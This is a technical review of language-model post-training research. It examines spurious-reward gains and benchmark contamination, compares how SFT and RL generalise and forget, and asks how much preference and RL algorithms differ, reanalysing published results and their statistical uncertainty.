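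The gains on Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics problems, are harder to explain by Qwen having already seen the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the endings of only 0.37% of them, about the same as Llama. Yet Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that, of six tests, Minerva and MATH-500 scores changed the most after training with spurious rewards. Either Qwen had seen the Minerva problems in a form that the completion test misses, or much of the gain on Minerva had another cause.

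### Looking for memorised answers inside the network

Yan and colleagues compared the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after this kind of training. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the actual text a higher probability. A perplexity of 2 means that the tokens had a typical probability of one half. During training with wrong-answer rewards, Qwen's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama and OLMo 2, both rose.

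To find where this happened, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this reproduced. Copying reproduced much of the gain up to layer 20, but far less at layer 21. In Llama, it reproduced very little at any layer. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it. However, copying earlier layers also worked well, so this test alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20.

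The researchers then strengthened or weakened particular neurons in this part of the network. According to the conference summary of *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, weakening them reduced the suspicious gains on familiar problems but left performance on new ones mostly unchanged. This is the best evidence that part of the gain came from memory, since weakening a general problem-solving method should have reduced performance on both.

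The main weakness is how Yan and colleagues chose the "memorised" problems. They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. That would also include problems Qwen could now solve because it used code more often. The new problems from LiveMathBench partly address this, but the model improved only slightly on them, so there was little gain for the intervention to remove. Scores on these problems rose with correct, wrong-answer and random rewards, which Yan and colleagues think reflects better formatting.

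### Gains that contamination can't explain

Chen and colleagues found that random rewards could also help a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 when the updates grew too large. The model also improved with clipping. The effect therefore isn't limited to Qwen, but these results don't rule out contamination as a cause, because they report that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

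Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide better evidence. They took saved versions of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its training and ran RL on newly generated arithmetic word problems. These are the average results for two versions:

| | Score before RL | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
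| After 5 billion tokens of mid-training | 13.5% | not given here | 26.8 points |

Random rewards hardly helped the model before mid-training, and their effect varied widely after it began. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average reached 59 to 77.5%, and the others did much worse. This variation may be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit in OLMo 2.

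The model can't have memorised the answers to newly generated problems, but it may have been trained on similar ones during mid-training. Random updates could then, by chance, have led it to use what it had learned from them. Even if such updates have no preferred direction, a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5.

To test whether the difference came from the answers or the model, Mao and colleagues took one version of the model from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the mid-training version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the pretraining version gained 2.9. When the pretraining version had written them, the mid-training version gained 4.5 points and the pretraining version gained 0.6. Both the quality of the answers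 and what the model had already learned affected the gains.

Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The best of 32 runs doesn't show how a typical run performs, but the model in that run can't have learned the answers to questions it was never given. It probably learned something more general, such as how to lay out its reasoning and finish with an answer.

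Random rewards can therefore work without contamination, although contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The rest seems to come from code, formatting and a low starting score, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. OLMo 2's gain on new arithmetic problems most likely came from an ability that it had acquired in mid-training but wasn't yet using reliably.

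### Three checks on a claim about RL

A run with random rewards is a useful control because it keeps the problems, prompts and number of updates the same but can't teach the model which answers are right. Correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but by about 75 points for OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining. A researcher who reported only the gain from correct rewards would overstate the reward's effect for Qwen and get it roughly right for OLMo. Both kinds of run need several random seeds because single runs vary so much.

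The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, along with tests on different model families. Shao and colleagues had shown the need for them by repeating two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but often did nothing for other models. Anyone who tested them only on Qwen could easily have credited the methods with a gain that depended on Qwen's earlier training.

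The test problems should also be newer than the model's training data, or freshly generated. A random-reward control won't reveal contamination if correct rewards are better than random ones at bringing out memorised answers. A second model family may also have been trained on the test. Using a different generation of the same family doesn't rule out contamination either, since Yan and colleagues found the same signs of it in Qwen3-8B. New problems aren't enough on their own, because OLMo 2 gained 26.8 points on new problems from rewards that contained no information about the answers.

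## Do reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning generalise differently, or do their data differ?

Comparing RL with SFT is harder than comparing two rewards, because RL and SFT usually train on different text. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title has become a slogan, is the best-known comparison of the two methods.

They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt said so. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and was then told to use "left" or "slightly right". The model had some SFT to begin with, and training continued with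 either more SFT or RL. These are the scores in per cent under the changed rules, counted step by step for V-IRL:

| | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL gained only about 3 points in the card game, so a large part of the contrast comes from SFT's decline. The 1.3% score is also suspiciously low, since picking directions at random should do better. Perhaps the model could still navigate but kept answering in compass points.

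### Transfer from mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked at whether training on mathematics helps with anything else. Across more than 20 published models, gains from RL carried over to other fields more often than gains from SFT. Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained their own from Qwen3-14B-Base, using the same mathematics problems for both methods. RL rewarded correct answers. SFT imitated correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode either on or off. These are the average scores, with four tests in each group:

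| | Base | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(For other reasoning, the paper prints averages of 60.0 for RL and 45.2 for SFT with thinking off, but the individual scores give 51.0 and 44.1.)

Huan and colleagues compare models by dividing the relative gain in another field by the relative gain in mathematics. This index can mislead. On other reasoning tasks, SFT with thinking off has an index of 741.5 and RL has one of 79.6, although the SFT model did worse on three of the four tests. Its index is high because it improved so little at mathematics.

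The drop on non-reasoning tasks is too large to be an artefact of the index. But although the SFT and RL models trained on the same problems, the SFT models copied another model's solutions, while the RL model learned from its own. Huan and colleagues found that SFT moved the model's output probabilities much further from the base model's than RL did, which could be due to the method or to the unfamiliar text.

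### A model that ignores its instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a simpler reason why SFT fails when the rules change. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban data had 3,981 positions, each with a good next move, always written as "up", "down", "left" or "right". Qwen then solved 98% of ordinary puzzles, but none when it was instructed to write 1 for up, 2 for down and so on.

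The researchers built a "fake environment" to test whether the model had lost the ability to plan. The prompt gave the new instructions, but the scoring program accepted only the old words, so a model that followed the prompt would fail every puzzle. Qwen solved 93%, so it was planning almost as well as before and ignoring the instructions. Every training prompt had described the moves the same way, so the model could do well in training without using the description.

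Llama also ignored the new instructions in the card game. It solved 71% of ordinary hands and none with the new card values, but 68% when the program scored its answers by the old values. Qwen solved about a quarter of hands with the new values and only 1% when scored by the old ones, so ignored instructions can't explain every failure.

To make the model read the instructions, Lin and colleagues named the four moves with random words in each training example and explained the words in the prompt. Separately, they added worked reasoning to the answers. These are Qwen's success rates in Sokoban, in per cent:

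| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves alone | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT with varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| SFT with worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| SFT with both | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| RL | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles. Worked reasoning helped with both, and the combination did best.

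This is good evidence that SFT can generalise to new instructions, but weaker evidence that it beats RL. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks. The RL models in the comparison got only ten steps of SFT on this reasoning before RL, and no RL run used varied prompts. RL also went badly for Llama, which solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles afterwards.

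### Matching the amount of text

Hou and colleagues tested whether SFT performs worse than RL because it usually trains on less text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of questions from other fields, including science, planning and common sense. RL raised the average score on these sets from 33.8 to 43.8.

For SFT, they collected solutions from two sources, the larger model Qwen3-14B and the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B itself. At first they used one correct solution per problem. Then they counted the attempts that the model had made at each problem during RL and gave SFT the same number. Matching only the correct attempts took 39,623 solutions and brought SFT's general reasoning to slightly below RL's. Matching all attempts added 98,641 solutions with wrong final answers:

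| SFT data | Solutions | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One per problem, from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| One per problem, from the RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| All attempts matched, from Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| All attempts matched, from the RL-trained model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| All attempts matched, 90% from the RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

The last mixture scored 0.6 points above RL, but each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference could easily be chance. Hou and colleagues also didn't repeat the training with other random seeds. The results support the claim that SFT matched RL, but not that it did better.

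More computation doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers repeated a smaller set of solutions to keep computation about the same, general reasoning got worse. They think the larger dataset helps because it contains more rare methods. Another model labelled the solutions, which yielded 138 methods, such as parity arguments and generating functions. One solution per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 of them, and eight per problem covered 132. When the researchers left out solutions with rare methods, the resulting model used those methods less on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It got 40 correct answers with them, compared with 108 for the model trained on the full mix. This shows that the model learns rare methods from the data, but not how much they add to the overall score.

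Imitating wrong solutions helps, perhaps because much of their reasoning is sound. Two models that checked samples of these solutions judged 82% and 91% of them to be mostly sound before the final answer. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with correct ones made little difference (43.4 against 43.7).

The individual test scores suggest that part of the original gap had little to do with reasoning. Nearly three quarters of RL's lead over SFT with one solution per problem came from MMLU-Pro and a variant of it. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%, but the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. It must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read, perhaps because it had learned to present answers as in a mathematics problem. Hou and colleagues give only averages for the larger datasets, so it isn't clear how much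 of the later improvement came from fixing this.

### RL still helped to make the data

In the best mixture, 90% of the text came from a model already trained with RL. SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions gained 9.9 points over the base model, while SFT on the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B alone gained 2.9 points. Matching the quantity of text therefore closed the gap only when most of the text came from the RL-trained model.

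So the SFT objective can pass on nearly all of RL's gain once somebody has run RL, much as distillation can pass on a teacher model's behaviour. A direct test of whether a developer could have skipped RL would use 138,264 solutions from the original Qwen2.5-7B, but the published comparison includes only the two other sources. The string experiments by Yuan and colleagues give some reason to doubt that RL could have been skipped, since training the model to imitate its own correct solutions helped much less than RL did.

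SFT seems to depend less on the RL-trained model's text for another base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on matched data scored 39.7 with solutions from Qwen3-14B, 42.1 with solutions from the RL-trained model, and 42.6 with an even mixture of the two, while RL scored 42.5. This suggests that no single proportion is always best.

RL also selects which problems the model learns from. SFT generalised better when Hou and colleagues removed the problems that the model had never solved during RL, even though this left only about 10,000 solutions. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from these problems or from those it always solves, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. According to Hou and colleagues, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage to this selection. That paper studies models that process both images and text, and filters the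 SFT data to get a similar effect.

### Changing the objective and keeping the data

The data aren't the whole explanation either. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, kept the same examples and changed only how much each token counts. Ordinary SFT pushes hardest on tokens that the model thought unlikely. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability p that the model currently gives it:

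L = −Σₜ p(yₜ) log p(yₜ)

The software treats the first p(yₜ) as a constant when computing the gradient. Training therefore raises the right token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to p(1 − p), rather than 1 − p as in ordinary SFT. This factor falls from 0.99 to 0.0099 for a token with a probability of 1%, but only from 0.5 to 0.25 for one with a probability of 50%. DFT thus largely ignores text that the model would be very unlikely to write.

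After training on 100,000 mathematics examples, the models had these average scores on five mathematics tests:

| | Base | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

Since the examples were the same, the difference between SFT and DFT must come from the weighting. But the tests only cover the subject the models trained on, so they don't show whether DFT helps with other subjects. The Qwen2.5-Math results should also be treated with some caution, because even random rewards or a different prompt can greatly improve those models. DFT may work partly by disturbing existing abilities less than SFT does.

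### Forgetting old abilities

Training on a new task can make a model worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. They ran SFT and RL with dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on unrelated tests. SFT could reach similar scores only by losing old abilities.

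Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the number game Countdown, then tested it on the other tasks as well as on mathematics and two safety tests. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and RL used GRPO. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

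| Trained on | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain on the task | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a small improvement. SFT on Countdown also harmed ordinary conversation. Before training, a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. This fell to 0.0% after SFT, but was 42.0% after RL. The SFT model had probably not lost all its knowledge, but was answering everything as if it were playing Countdown. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining brought back forgotten abilities.

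### Fresh answers or a different objective?

RL differs from SFT in two main ways that could explain this. It trains on the model's own current answers (on-policy data), and it can learn from wrong answers as well as correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these using four methods on the science questions:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
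| Fixed answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers generated at every step. It caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which trains on pairs of correct and wrong answers, caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. In this test, forgetting therefore depended on the source of the answers, not on whether training included wrong ones.

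Chen and colleagues came to the same conclusion by removing parts of the RL algorithm. Models trained using GRPO without the KL penalty forgot no more than those trained with it, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Models trained using REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that doesn't compare attempts within a group, learned the new tasks less well than those trained using GRPO but usually forgot just as little.

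The researchers then made SFT gradually more on-policy. In one version, the model generated all its answers before training began and then trained on the correct ones. This still caused severe forgetting. In another version, the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the problems. This eventually matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run also worked fairly well, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than RL. Limiting forgetting therefore doesn't require new answers at every training step, which matters because generating them that often takes a lot of compute.

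### How far does KL divergence explain forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues think on-policy data helps because it keeps the model close to its starting point. They use the term "RL's razor" to mean that, among the many ways to solve a new task, RL tends to find those with a low KL divergence from the original model.

They illustrate this with a small network that has to show whether a handwritten digit is even or odd by answering with any digit of the same parity. Many different distributions over answers therefore score 100%. Suppose the original network, given a 4, assigns 50% to "4", 30% to "6" and 20% to "9". The closest fully correct distribution drops "9" and scales up the other two in proportion, to 62.5% and 37.5%. Its KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.8), or 0.22. SFT on labels that are always "6" would also produce correct answers, but with a divergence of log(1/0.3), or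 1.20. RL rewards "4" and "6" equally, so the reward doesn't favour such a large change.

The researchers could measure forgetting because the network had learned to recognise pictures of clothing before this training. KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Changes in the weights accounted for 34 to 58%, depending on the measure, and the sparsity of RL's updates was a rounding effect here too. The researchers also ran SFT on the correct labels that gave the lowest possible divergence. This version forgot less than RL, so SFT can retain old abilities very well with the right labels.

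That choice was possible because the task has only ten answers. For language models, nobody can list all the correct texts, and the relationship is looser. KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks, or about 27% of the variation. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 71% comes from a fitted curve and the 0.52 from a straight line.

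Some of Chen and colleagues' results don't fit a simple rule that more divergence means more forgetting. After RL on Countdown, a 1-billion-parameter Llama had a divergence of 70.6 and had forgotten nothing. After SFT on its own MMLU answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen had a divergence of 3.0 and had lost 14 points on other tasks. KL values from different tasks may not be comparable, partly because longer answers add more tokens to the sum. But more divergence can also come with less forgetting within a single task. SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model's MMLU answers gave the same Qwen model a larger divergence (9.2) but a smaller loss (11.9 points).

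In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SFT on a model's own correct answers often moved the model far from the original. This is surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the distribution closest to that model among those that contain only correct answers. Training on such answers should therefore change the model little. A likely reason for the larger change is that Chen and colleagues used at most five answers per problem and trained on them twice, so the model could fit those particular texts too closely, even though it had generated them itself. A model that regularly generates new answers during training can't keep fitting the same few.

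RL can also cause forgetting. Chen and colleagues simulated training with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. RL could usually move the new-task curve without disturbing the old one, while SFT disturbed both. But when they moved the new task far enough from the starting point, RL disturbed the old-knowledge curve too.

### What remains a property of the method

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" fairly accurately describes SFT as developers usually run it, on a fixed set of answers from another model, often with one answer per problem and the same prompt throughout. It describes the SFT objective itself poorly, because SFT loses much or all of its disadvantage in the experiments above when the training data have varied prompts, worked reasoning, more solutions per problem or regularly refreshed answers. These experiments used models of at most 14 billion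 parameters, so the results could differ in much larger ones.

RL does have a lasting advantage because it produces suitable data during training. The current model writes the answers, which are scored by the reward, and problems that are far too easy or too hard drop out automatically. With SFT, someone has to supply the data, and in Lin and Hou's work much of the best data came from RL. If a developer changes SFT to sample new answers from the current model at every step and train only on the correct ones, the result is 1–0 Reinforce, which Shenfeld and colleagues count as RL.

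This advantage depends on the model sometimes succeeding. Lin and colleagues' base models rarely earned a reward in Sokoban or the card game, and Chu and colleagues needed SFT to get their model to answer in a usable format before RL could improve it. In such cases the first useful examples have to come from elsewhere, even if learning from them makes the model lose some of its old abilities.

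## How much does the choice of algorithm matter when the rest is held fixed?

Dynamic Fine-Tuning beat ordinary SFT when both used the same examples, so the choice of algorithm can matter by itself. Developers have dozens of algorithms to choose from, especially for preference training, and most were introduced in papers reporting that they beat older ones. Those papers used different models, data and tests. When researchers compare closely related algorithms in the same setup, the differences between them are usually smaller than the differences between datasets, and often too small to distinguish from chance.

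### How PPO and DPO learn from preferences

Both methods start from pairs of answers to the same prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected one y₋. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, needs a reward model r first, which developers train to minimise

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the average score while a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point p₀.

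DPO does without the separate reward model. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀(y | x) · e^(r/β). Solving this for the reward gives β log(p/p₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β [ log(p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)) − log(p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x)) ] )

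At the start of training, the model's probabilities p equal the reference model's probabilities p₀, so the DPO loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. Halving the preferred answer's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth gives the same loss. Both answers can become less likely during training because the loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's.

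In theory, PPO and DPO should produce the same model. In practice, PPO keeps generating new text, while DPO trains on pairs of answers collected beforehand. PPO also takes much more computation, and its result depends on how well the reward model scores answers that nobody has rated.

### Varying the data and the algorithm separately

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made an early attempt to separate the effects of the algorithm and the data. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with SFT, and averaged its scores on 11 tests. For five preference datasets, they trained it with DPO on the pairs and with PPO on a reward model built from the same pairs. Before preference training, the model scored 56.8:

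| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Ivison and colleagues found that good preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, while PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the 8% is a gain over the model before preference training. In the table, which allows a fairer comparison, changing the dataset under DPO moved the average score by up to 6.3 points, while changing the algorithm moved it by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

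The average difference is only 0.7 points because larger differences in individual areas partly cancel. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were also far more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems, which may explain some of their advantage there.

Later studies kept DPO and varied only the data. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same Llama model on five public datasets with identical settings. Its average score over 14 tests rose from 50.1 to between 50.2 and 54.0, depending on the dataset. A dataset of programming pairs raised its score on the coding test HumanEval from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. Someone who knew only that the model had been trained with DPO couldn't have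 predicted either change. The datasets also differed in size, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the pairs' quality.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, had a reward model rank five answers to each prompt, so they could vary the preferred or the rejected answer while holding the other fixed. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to everyday requests, improving the preferred answer raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the rejected answer was always the worst of the five. When the preferred answer was always the best, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever answer was rejected.

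Their explanation is that DPO's ideal solution multiplies an answer's original probability by

(share among preferred answers / share among rejected answers)^(1/β)

and then rescales. If an answer makes up 30% of the preferred answers and 10% of the rejected ones, then at β = 1 its weight triples. Changing the rejected answers has little effect on this ratio if the change only involves answers that are rare among the preferred ones.

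The pattern is clear on AlpacaEval 2 but not on GSM8K, where changing either side moved the score by 1.8 points. AlpacaEval's judge and the ranking model may also share biases, such as one towards a certain style, which would exaggerate the effect of the ranking.

Pan and colleagues also compared DPO with plain SFT on the preferred answers. When DPO's rejected answers came from the model being trained, DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8. So in that setup, imitating good answers gave most of the improvement that DPO did.

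### Nineteen alternatives to DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares algorithms much more broadly, with about 240 training runs in one codebase. Li trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K's training problems. In one part of the study, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each.

Plain DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. Eleven of the 19 variants averaged higher and eight averaged lower. The best, ORPO, beat DPO by 4.1 points, with a p-value of 0.013, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1.3% of the time. But if every variant were equal to DPO and the 19 comparisons were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% threshold 62% of the time. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19, to 0.26%, a standard adjustment called the Bonferroni correction.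 Only SimPO's difference from DPO met this stricter threshold, and SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than DPO.

This is good evidence against large gains from rewriting the DPO loss, but it doesn't show that the variants are equal. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. By a standard calculation, a variant with the same spread would need a true gain of nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. Li puts the detectable gain at about 1 point, which can't be right, since ORPO's lead was four times that and still failed the test.

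*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) gives some independent support from a very different task, writing product reviews in a user's style. It reports that four alternatives, including ORPO, didn't consistently beat plain DPO on this task.

SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. Li set β to 0.1 for both SimPO and DPO, but the same β has a different effect in each, because DPO adds up log-probabilities over a whole answer while SimPO averages them over the tokens.

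### A ranking that depends on the scoring

Li also compared methods across model sizes and found that their order reversed. At 3 billion parameters SFT came first and SimPO last, while at 7 billion SimPO came first and SFT last. Li credits the reversal to scale. These scores required the answer in a prescribed format, though, and Li also gives scores under a flexible rule that accepts an answer in other forms:

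| | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | not given |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter model could already solve most of the problems but rarely gave the answer in the required format. SFT raised its score by 7 points under strict scoring. Under flexible scoring, all three methods left the model below its starting score, and SFT lowered it by 19 points.

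Format also accounts for much of the apparent effect of scale. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters raised DPO's score by 67 points under strict scoring and by 42 under flexible scoring. For SimPO the gains were 79 and 40. At 7 billion, SimPO came first under strict scoring but fourth of five under flexible scoring, behind DPO and two other variants, IPO and KTO. SFT fell from first to last between the two sizes under both rules. Flexible scoring may pick up a stray number that the model wrote after its answer, so neither rule simply gives the true score.

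All the 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, while the main runs on smaller models trained every weight. Li checked whether this difference mattered at 3 billion parameters, where LoRA and full training gave similar strict scores (18.0 and 18.4 for SFT, for example). LoRA is therefore unlikely to have caused the reversal, but the 3-billion-parameter model mostly failed on format, and nobody ran full training at 7 billion.

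A software error weakens the ranking further. Li's code didn't pass the random seed to the part that orders the data, so changing the seed made no difference to runs of SFT, DPO and similar methods. After fixing this, Li retrained the smaller models. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored 51.2% before the fix and between 48.2% and 49.6% in three runs after it. Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs, so their ranking rests on effectively one seed per method. The error also makes the study of DPO variants hard to interpret, because Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same loss for every seed, yet lists different accuracies for every method's five runs.

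At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 on MATH, a harder test. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used in training. The MATH result is weak evidence about the algorithms, because a score of 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of 0.63 points, which is larger than the 0.54-point spread. The result fits a simpler explanation, that a short training run on school problems had little effect on other problems, whichever algorithm was used. The methods might well have differed more on MATH if the models had been trained on it.

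Li also varied more than the formula. SFT learned from GSM8K's written solutions, while DPO learned from pairs of the model's own attempts, so the difference between their results partly reflects the data. The version of GRPO that scored highest at 1.5 billion parameters (58.0%, against 54.4% for SFT) used about 12 times as much processor time as SFT. Li's summary that the loss function makes a difference of about 1 point is also hard to reconcile with the other GRPO results. A version that limits updates at the level of whole answers scored 39.6%, and another collapsed to 5.2%, probably because of a fault or a bad setting.

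### Small changes to GRPO

Some algorithms with different names are mathematically almost the same. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other attempts in the group from each attempt's score, while GRPO includes the attempt itself in the average. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, a correct one gets 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 under RLOO and 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 under GRPO, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A wrong one gets −0.29 under RLOO and −0.25 under GRPO. In groups of 8, RLOO's values are always 8/7 of these GRPO values, so the choice of average only rescales the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, therefore tells readers to expect a modest difference.

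*TTVS* (2026) compared three algorithms, GRPO, DAPO and OPO, within one training method and found similar results. GRPO and DAPO both scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, or 11 of 30 problems. With so few problems, a real difference between the algorithms could easily have gone unnoticed.

The choice can matter more when one algorithm is unstable. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compares three algorithms for models that search for information before answering. GRPO frequently collapsed during training, while PPO and the older REINFORCE converged. REINFORCE was the most accurate overall. The paper proposes that GRPO collapsed because attempts within a group vary so much over many search steps that their average is a poor reference point. Other settings might have prevented the collapse, but the instability is still relevant to a developer choosing among the three.

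### How much scores vary by chance

Suppose a model answers 30 problems once each and gets 30% right. The standard error of that score is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084, or about 8.4 points

When someone compares two reasoning models with one run each on AIME, the difference between their scores has a standard error of nearly 12 points if the models' errors are independent.

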